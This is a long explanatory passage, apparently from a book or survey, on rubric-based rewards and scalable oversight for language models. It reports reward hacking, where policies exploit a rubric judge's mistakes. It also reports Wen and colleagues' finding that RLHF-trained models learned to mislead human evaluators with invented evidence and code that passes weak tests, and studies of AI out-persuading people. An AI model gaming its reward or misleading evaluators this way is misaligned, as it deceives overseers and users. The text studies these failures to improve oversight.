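People still wrote the principles, the judge's worked examples and 42,496 of the provoking prompts. They also supplied all the helpfulness labels and made more than 18,000 comparisons to test the finished models. The researchers had chosen the principles informally and recommended that a wider group of people redevelop them. Each of the judge's comparisons used one of 16 principles, picked at random, so each principle governed about 11,000 comparisons and a badly worded one could do far more damage than a careless crowdworker.

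### Scoring an answer with a rubric

General principles can't specify what a good answer to a particular medical question contains, but a rubric written for that question can. In the version that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, developed at the data company Scale AI, the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

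The rubric has $k$ criteria, and $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$. The judge sets $c_j$ to 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and to 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between long and short rubrics. If the rubric has a single criterion and a program checks it, the formula gives an ordinary verifiable reward.

One question in their medical data asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. His base deficit, which measures how much base the blood lacks, is 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre. According to the reference answer, full correction would take 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but he should get only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

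Suppose a model answers: "A base deficit of 40 means severe acidosis, so proceed with caution. Full correction takes 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours, and watch for leakage around the drip." The table applies a shortened version of the question's rubric to this answer, with the weights the researchers used in training.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
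| Applies the formula for the bicarbonate requirement | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 1.0 | Yes |
| Shows the calculation before giving the lower dose | 0.7 | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and his three blood values | 0.7 | No, only the weight |
| Notes that the base deficit means severe acidosis that needs caution | 0.3 | Yes |
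| Mentions the risks of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No |

The answer earns 3.0 of 5.3 points, so its reward is 0.57. An answer that met every other criterion but recommended 300 mEq, twice the safe dose, would earn 4.3 points and a reward of 0.81. A weighted sum can't treat one error as disqualifying. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10, so that the judge determines how much each failure affects the rating.

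### Rubrics as Rewards

The researchers tested both versions on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics, using a reference answer to each question. The policy, a 7-billion-weight model from Alibaba, wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-4o-mini judged them. For comparison, the researchers trained the same policy with three simpler rewards: the judge's direct rating from 1 to 10, its rating when given a reference answer, and its verdicts on a fixed list of generic criteria.

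Giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating worked best. The relative gain over direct ratings was up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. The advantage over ratings with a reference answer was small. The generic criteria did worse because they missed what each question required.

The HealthBench gain warrants some caution because GPT-4o-mini marked the answers in both training and the test. A policy that had learned to exploit the judge's errors during training could have benefited from the same errors in the test. The gain was far smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which depends much less on a judge.

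A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, shows how much the source of the rubric matters.

| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Direct ratings | 23.9 |
| Ratings with a reference answer in view | 31.7 |
| AI-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8 |
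| AI-written rubrics based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

Showing the judge a reference answer produced about two thirds of the total gain over direct ratings. A rubric written by a model without a reference answer was hardly better than the reference answer alone. AI-written rubrics matched human-written ones only when the model could draw on a good answer, so the expert contributed the reference answer instead of the rubric. Word-overlap metrics also depended on good references.

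Rubrics also helped judges agree with people. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that practitioners had approved and made worse versions of them. Judges of every size picked the better version more often with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

### Training the judge and the rubric writer

Comparing answers in pairs can distinguish answers that a judge would rate the same. But pairwise judging requires more calls to the judge, and the judge may favour an answer because of its position. To counter this position bias, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, present each pair in both orders. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it loses both. A judge that always chooses the first answer therefore gives every answer 0.5.

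Rubric-ARM trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them. It uses stored pairs of answers, each labeled to show which answer is better. The first model reads the prompt and writes a rubric, and the second applies it to both answers, reasons about each criterion and chooses one. If the choice matches the label, the model being trained gets a reward of 1. The models train in turns, so neither has to adapt to changes in the other as it learns.

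The judge is trained first, because a rubric writer can learn little from a judge that misapplies good rubrics. Reversing the order lowered the average score on tests of judging from 74.8 to 72.4. The same base model scored 58.9 when prompted without training. Creative writing remained difficult for Rubric-ARM, which scored 63.2 per cent on a set of writing comparisons it had not trained for, though this was the best result among the judges tested.

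A rubric can keep a reasoning judge focused on the question. In one test prompt, a description of wars between nations precedes the question of whether a thumb war is violent. One judge that reasoned without a rubric produced confused reasoning and no decision, and another chose an answer about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM wrote a strict requirement that the answer address thumb wars and chose correctly. Xu and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, but their results for training policies also favored Rubric-ARM. A 7-billion-weight policy's average on tests of instruction-following and chat rose from 46.8 to 55.4 with Rubric-ARM as the judge and to 52.3 with a reasoning judge that used no rubric. Rubric-ARM was also several times faster, because it replaced long reasoning with a short rubric.

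*Open Rubric System* (2026) combines pairwise judging with program checks. Its reward for answer $o$ to question $q$ is

$$R(q,o)=s_{o,\text{ref}}+\gamma\sum_{c}\phi_c(o)$$

The judge compares the answer with a reference answer, using a rubric adapted to that pair, and $s_{o,\text{ref}}$ is the weighted result. Each $\phi_c$ checks an objective requirement, such as a word limit, and $\gamma$ sets how much these checks count. The specific rubrics follow from a general one, which the system's designers keep refining to make the judge more accurate. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes similar evidence from training on a mix of closed problems and open-ended questions, where verifiable and rubric rewards together worked better than either alone.

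Training a rubric writer on preferences doesn't remove the biases in those preferences. If labellers tend to choose longer answers, a criterion for thoroughness will help the judge predict their choices, so training will favour it. But because the criterion is written down, a developer can read it and object to it.

### When the policy exploits the judge

A policy trained on rubric scores can learn to meet more of the criteria or to give answers that the judge wrongly credits. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, measured how much of each happens in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one in each field. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same answers against the same rubrics,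 but its scores were not used in training.

The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*. On answers the model wrote before training, this judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones. The strong judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 per cent in both fields but cost much more to run.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They calculated what share of these new credits, weighted by importance, all three panel models rejected. If the judge newly credited ten equally important criteria and all three models rejected the same four, the share was 40 per cent. The measure is conservative because a credit did not count as rejected if even one panel model accepted it.

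| New credits that the whole panel rejected | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. By the end of the medical run, most of what the policy had newly learned was how to earn reward from the judge's mistakes. Policies with 14 and 32 billion weights showed the same rise in medicine, so the problem wasn't limited to small models.

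Results on HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics were not used in this training, differed similarly between the two judges. With the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score kept improving for longer and held its gains. The policy had therefore learned something useful from the weak judge, but training had gone on too long.

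The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the mistake that the judge had made. The bicarbonate answer above can illustrate all three kinds.

- *Partial credit for a compound criterion* (36.0 per cent of cases). The criterion asks for several things, and the judge accepts some of them. It might credit the answer for using the patient's data when it uses only his weight.
- *Treating something implied as stated* (34.6 per cent). The answer recommends the low dose without explaining why, and the judge supplies the explanation itself.
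- *Matching too loosely* (29.4 per cent). The answer warns about leakage around the drip, and the judge counts this as a warning about correcting the acidity too fast.

A judge that made all three mistakes would raise that answer's reward from 0.57 to a perfect 1. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three mistakes were almost the same for both and barely changed during training. A better judge therefore makes fewer of these mistakes but still makes all three kinds.

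The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' verdicts with those of medical and scientific experts, using macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel models scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Since the strong judge matched the experts about as well as the panel did, it may have been right to give some of the credits that the panel rejected. The weak judge was only four to six points behind, yet training with it went much worse.

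Running a panel is expensive, so the researchers also proposed a check that uses only the policy. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\text{average per token of }\big[\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x,C)\big]$$

Here $C$ is the rubric and $o$ is an answer written with the rubric in view. The difference is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the difference peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of training. A designer could use the difference to decide when to stop training, though each of these results comes from a single run.

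### When the rubric leaves something out

The second problem persists even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge to answers from the same model before this training. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it did not.

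The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by about one point. The judges preferred the original model in all four runs, though training with the strong judge roughly halved the loss in medicine and reduced it further in science. The closest case was the scientific policy trained with the strong judge, which won 37.6 per cent of the time.

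This is probably because rubrics mostly list things to include. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Only 8.6 per cent depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. During training, the answers went from meeting 27.6 per cent of the criteria for presence to meeting 42.5 per cent, but fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent on the criteria for correctness or omission. Medical answers became 2.8 times as long under the strong judge and contained more false claims as well as more true ones. The bicarbonate rubric, for example, has no criterion that would penalise an answer for adding three paragraphs about kidney disease, even if two of them were wrong.

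This evidence is correlational, and the judges without a rubric still had instructions in their prompt to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it makes the judges more likely to decide against long answers. No doctors compared the two sets of answers, so the experiment does not show how strongly a person would prefer the original model.

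A rubric can also include criteria for what to avoid, but it cannot list every way a response can go wrong. When Gunjal and colleagues removed such criteria, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 per cent. They suggest that a model writing a rubric has trouble anticipating the mistakes a policy will make. HealthBench may also have failed to detect a benefit, since 76 per cent of the weight in its own rubrics rewards responses for including something.

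### The gap between writing and judging

A designer can also change the criteria during training, before the policy has time to exploit them. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, did this for short stories and medical advice, using no judge more capable than the policy itself. The approach relies on the *generation-verification gap*, the idea that a model can recognise a better answer than it usually writes. They define the gap as

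$$\bar V^{(N)}-\bar G$$

where $\bar G$ is the average quality of a single answer and $\bar V^{(N)}$ is the average quality of the answer that the model picks from $N$ of its own.

The researchers tested whether the gap exists for fiction by having models with 4 and 8 billion weights write $N$ stories per prompt, compare every pair and pick the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories to be better than single attempts even with $N = 2$. The advantage grew with $N$ and was greater for the larger model.

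Even a poor judge can have a positive gap. If two answers differ in quality by $d$ and the model picks the better one with probability $p$, the expected gain over choosing at random is $(p-\tfrac12)d$, which is positive even for a model that is right only 55 per cent of the time. The training experiment is more informative because it shows how much a policy can improve when trained with such a judge.

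In that experiment, a frozen copy of the original model judges eight stories at a time, comparing every pair on one criterion. A story's reward for the criterion is the share of the other seven that it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. A story that beats six of the seven others on the newest criterion and three of the seven on every earlier one gets a reward of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac67+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac37\approx0.64$.

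The interval of 100 steps came from trial runs with a single criterion, in which performance on that criterion kept improving but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Win rates levelled off within a few hundred steps under a fixed rubric but kept rising past step 1,000 with changing criteria, which also kept the policy's writing more varied.

On a fiction test judged by GPT-5.2, the 4-billion-weight policy beat its original version 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for a policy trained as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Three professional annotators, who compared 500 pairs of stories each, preferred the new policy to the original 70.5 per cent of the time. This is stronger evidence than most rubric studies offer, though the annotators didn't evaluate the policy trained on the fixed rubric. The AI judges were less consistent, and on another writing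 test Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the new policy in 59.2 per cent of comparisons but gave it a slightly lower rubric score than the original.

The method's two parts, comparing answers in pairs and changing the criteria, mattered to different degrees for stories and medical advice. For stories, pairwise judging with a fixed rubric achieved a win rate of 69.6 per cent, compared with 55.7 per cent when the criteria changed but each story was scored separately. For medical advice, separate scores worked almost as well as comparisons, with a gain of 13.4 per cent on HealthBench against 14.6 per cent for the full method. Motwani and colleagues explain that a judge can check fairly directly whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, but has no fixed scale for how clear a plot is.

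Comparisons also take more computation, since eight answers form 28 pairs for each criterion, or 364 comparisons per prompt with all 13 medical criteria. The researchers specified the criteria in advance and drew the medical ones from HealthBench's rubrics, so the policy was trained on general versions of the standards later used to grade it.

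## Why people cannot supervise everything directly

The learned supervisors described so far all depend on people's judgments at some point. The simplest arrangement is *direct supervision*, in which a person judges the output without help. Direct supervision was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, but it may not be enough for much of what people now want from language models.

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, traces the name for this problem, *scalable oversight*, to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. They defined it as the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI models, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). According to the survey, frequent evaluation by people is expensive, and some outputs are too complex for people to evaluate well. A larger budget can pay for more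 evaluations, but it doesn't correct mistaken ones. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on complexity and defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

### How a mistaken belief becomes a reward

The argument that direct supervision will fail for some goals has four premises:

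1. Training rewards what the evaluator believes is good.
2. For some outputs, that belief is wrong in a consistent direction.
3. A supervisor trained on such beliefs learns the error.
4. Optimisation then favours outputs that exploit the error.

The first premise is close to a description of the method. Let $q(y)$ be the true quality of an answer $y$ and $e(y)$ the evaluator's error, so that the evaluator believes the quality to be $q(y)+e(y)$. Training then favours any change in the policy's answers for which

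$$\Delta q+\Delta e>0$$

on average. A change that makes the answers worse still satisfies this if it increases the evaluator's error by more.

Suppose a model answers half of a set of hard questions correctly. Evaluators approve 90 per cent of the correct answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, so they approve 65 per cent overall. The model then learns to support its answers with invented citations. Evaluators still approve 90 per cent of the correct answers but now approve 85 per cent of the wrong ones, so overall approval rises to 87.5 per cent even though the model answers no more questions correctly. Learning to answer every question correctly would have raised approval only to 90 per cent and would have been far harder.

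How often this happens depends on how often people err in the same direction. An evaluator may have too much to judge, lack the expertise to judge it, lack access to a deciding fact, have to decide before the consequences appear, or be persuaded by the output itself. These limits call for different remedies, and some are more likely than others to cause consistent errors.

### More output than people can read

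*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one software company's records to examine what happens to human review when output grows quickly. It follows 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, when about 90 per cent of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work.

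| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. These figures imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests passed without any human review.

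The company wasn't using these reviews to train a model, but the pattern matters for training. Most of the extra reviews were approvals. A reviewer may have read the work carefully before approving it without comment, and we can't tell from the records how often that happened. But if overloaded evaluators approve work they haven't read closely, their mistakes will mostly be accepting bad work, and training a policy on those approvals will do little to discourage errors that take time to find.

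Mathematicians faced the same problem in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro. A specialist who needed two days to read each manuscript carefully would take more than six working years to read them all.

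OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers, and OpenAI revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. These quick corrections are encouraging, but they don't show how many errors remain in manuscripts that nobody has read closely.

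A shortage of graders does not by itself limit what a model can learn. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao said of the long proofs a model would write while training for the International Mathematical Olympiad, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those". A month later OpenAI announced that a model had solved five of that year's six problems, with three former medallists grading its proofs. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* reports OpenAI's claim that it hadn't trained the model specifically on such problems. If so, the model used skill it had learned on other tasks, and people had to grade only the final test. OpenAI gave few details of the training, so it is unclear which tasks and rewards produced the skill.

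### Work that only an expert can judge

Hiring more evaluators doesn't help if they can't follow the work. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, consists of ten research-level problems set by leading mathematicians in their own fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, OpenAI considered at least five of its ten proofs likely to be correct, but one that it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. Others were still under review.

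Even specialists had trouble with some of the 722 manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a mathematician whose colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about proofs that no computer had checked. About 42 per cent of the main results came with a version for the proof assistant Lean.

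An evaluator who knows they lack the expertise to judge an answer may guess, which produces random errors. Errors become consistent when an evaluator judges accuracy by an unreliable cue, such as a confident tone. Some of Ziegler and colleagues' labellers, for example, seem to have taken copied sentences as a sign of accuracy. A policy can learn to include such cues in every answer, even the wrong ones.

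### Facts that are hidden or still to come

In OpenAI's 2017 work, a simulated robot hand fooled evaluators by only appearing to grasp an object. The evaluators had enough time and needed no expertise, but they couldn't judge depth from a single camera view. Two attempts that look the same to the evaluator will receive the same verdict on average, so training favours whichever is easier to produce, which in this case was holding the hand in front of the object rather than grasping it.

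OpenAI acknowledged that its method was only as good as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looks correct. More evaluators watching the original picture would have made the same mistake. Someone had to notice the fake grasp and realise what information was missing before adding the white lines that solved the problem. With language models, the missing information may be in a source document that the rater hasn't opened, or in the log of a test that the model claims to have run.

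Sometimes the evidence needed to judge the work doesn't exist yet. He and colleagues found no short-run signs that the reduced review had let bad code through. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and in the 7 or 14 days after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a pull request for a new feature.

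Results on these measures are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the measures miss many defects and can't show whether the code will be easy to change later. A confusing function can pass every one of these checks and delay a colleague by a week next year. Studies conflict on whether AI-written code creates such problems. Some found that it does, while a controlled experiment found no penalty when other developers later extended code written with AI. A reward based on verdicts at the time of merging can't reflect whether these problems appear later. OpenAI described a similar failure with its flattering GPT-4o update, saying it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

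### Output that changes the evaluator's mind

An output can also influence the judgment of the person evaluating it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The table compares the change in ratings with the change after a chat about a neutral topic.

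| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from quantity. In the first experiment they wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to the debaters' speed and length, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also reduced checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate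 claims did.

Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Limiting the speed and length of the AI's replies lowered participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they felt they had learned by about 12 points each. Raters of chatbot answers often judge similar qualities, so a reward based on their impressions could favour answers that make more claims, whether or not the claims are true.

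Most of the effect was temporary. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, AI raised participants' donations to charity by more than three times as much as the canvassers did, but neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later. A judgment collected right after a conversation can therefore reflect an opinion that the evaluator will no longer hold a few months later.

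The researchers had instructed these models to persuade, and the participants gave opinions on policy rather than checking answers. The experiments show that current models can shift people's judgments, but not that ordinary training for approval teaches models to do so.

### An experiment on misleading people by accident

There is also reason to doubt that optimisation exploits human errors in practice. A policy normally trains against a learned supervisor, not against people, and a person may easily spot the bad outputs that the supervisor wrongly scores highly. For example, the garbled summaries that scored well on ROUGE did not fool people. A policy would mislead people only if something it learned from the supervisor's errors also worked on human evaluators.

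In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can teach models to mislead people without anyone intending it. They used two tasks whose correct answers they could establish independently.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Earlier evaluators with no time limit had established the right answers. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The program counted as correct if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34 per problem.

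The policies had 7 billion weights and were first trained to imitate human work. For the reading task, the researchers then trained one policy against a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another against a general reward model based on users' choices between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

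The main experiment used two groups of evaluators: 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

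| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the wrong outputs were. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up making more errors than they would have by tossing a coin.

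Training had changed the policies' outputs in ways that made errors harder to find. The evaluators had not become careless, since readers used the full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540). Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became more tangled, so the students relied more on their own three to five tests, all of which these programs could pass. In one example, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8 per cent of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the earlier model's program, but the evaluator had more trouble finding its errors.

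The researchers also trained policies with rewards for answers that were actually correct. These policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The models are also several generations old. The 2026 experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues are more recent, but their judges were weak and strong AI models rather than people. Wen and colleagues show that all four premises can hold at once under fairly ordinary conditions, but they don't show how common this is with current models or with evaluators who have more time.

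### What direct supervision would need in order to work

Rewarding the evaluator's belief is harmless when the belief is right, and it often will be, because checking is often easier than doing. The backflip is one example, and mathematics offers a more demanding one. According to Mint, OpenAI says its model took about 88 hours to find its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Once a proof is written in Lean, a program can check it without taste or expertise, and persuasive wording can't get a bad step accepted.

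This defence holds only if the check covers what the evaluator cares about and remains reliable when the policy trains against it. The students in the 2024 experiment could run the programs, which is much easier than writing them, but the policy had learned to write programs that passed the kind of test the students tended to write. Lean is far more robust, but it verifies only the formal version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, the successful check did not prove that the written argument was sound. An expert also has to compare the formal statement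 with the question people meant to ask.

Evaluators' errors may also cancel out. If each evaluator is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of eleven is right about 92 per cent of the time. This works only if each evaluator is right more than half the time *on the outputs that training favours* and their errors have different causes.

The 2024 results show how training can remove the first condition. If every wrong answer in the reading task had the same chance of fooling each evaluator, that chance was 41 per cent before training with the task-specific reward model and 65 per cent after. A majority of eleven evaluators would have approved only about 27 per cent of the wrong answers before training, but about 85 per cent after. Adding evaluators would therefore have reduced these errors before training and increased them after. Most evaluators (between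 71 and 90 per cent, depending on the task and reward) made more errors when judging the trained model's answers. Choosing a more varied group may not help much, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage held in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups they examined.

The learned supervisor may end up with a better standard than the people who taught it. Training moves the network toward a rule that fits their verdicts. If their mistakes follow no pattern, the simplest rule that fits may be the intended standard, and the network can learn it without learning the mistakes.

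When the mistakes do follow a pattern, whether this can work depends on what the labels contain. Suppose a reward model for the robot hand receives the exact positions of the hand and the object, which the evaluators never saw. It could learn to reward a real grasp, or anything that looks like a grasp from the camera. Both rules fit nearly all the early clips, but in any clip where they disagree, the evaluators' label fits the wrong one. The reward model will therefore learn the intended rule only if the labels include few such clips, or if the network's earlier training makes a real grasp much easier for it to recognise. More labels from the same camera would add evidence for the wrong rule.

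Better labels help but don't guarantee success. The task-specific reward model in the reading experiment learned from evaluators who had no time limit and were told to do their best, yet the policy trained against it still misled people. The labels may have contained too many consistent errors, or the reward model may have been too weak to learn the difference between a true argument and a convincing one. Researchers have tried to separate these explanations by training strong models on labels that are wrong in known ways.

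## Helping the evaluator with decomposition, critique, debate and weak supervision

One approach is to train a stronger model on the evaluator's flawed labels and measure how much it can learn despite the mistakes. Most other research on scalable oversight tries to improve the labels through *assisted supervision*, in which AI systems help the evaluator judge. They can divide the work into parts, point out flaws or argue with each other. Many of the experiments use a weaker model in place of a person, which is faster and cheaper but can't show how people respond to the help.

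### Dividing the task

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling*, which trains the evaluator's helpers in the same way as the policy they help to judge. A person first trains an agent, $A_1$, with an ordinary reward model on a task they can judge alone. $A_1$ then helps the person judge $A_2$'s attempts at a harder task, and $A_2$ in turn helps them judge $A_3$.

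One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every reward would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so a person can judge how well the assistants do them.

The method assumes that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may take as much work as finding it. They propose also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce. The assistants must also help evaluate every aspect of the next agent's work that matters, because the agent may change any neglected aspect in an undesirable way. The paper reports no experiment and leaves open whether one agent's mistakes cause larger mistakes in the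 next.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried a simple form of decomposition. A program cuts a book into passages and GPT-3 summarises each one. The model then summarises groups of these summaries, and so on until one summary remains. If each summary is a tenth as long as its source, a novel of 100,000 words is reduced to 10,000 words after the first round and 1,000 after the second.

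| Level | Texts to summarise | Words in each text |
|---|---|---|
| Passages of the novel | 100 | 1,000 |
| Groups of ten passage summaries | 10 | 1,000 |
| All ten group summaries | 1 | 1,000 |

At every level, a labeller comparing two summaries reads 1,000 words of source text and two 100-word summaries. If the novel were not divided, the labeller would have to read all of it first, which Wu and colleagues estimate would make each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

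"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested its model on 40 popular books from 2020 that were not in the training data. Two people read each book in full, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15 per cent scored 5, but their average was well below that of the human summaries. Many of the model's summaries read like a list of events. People judged both the training data and the final test, and the final judges had read the books, so their ratings are stronger evidence than a model's ratings would be.

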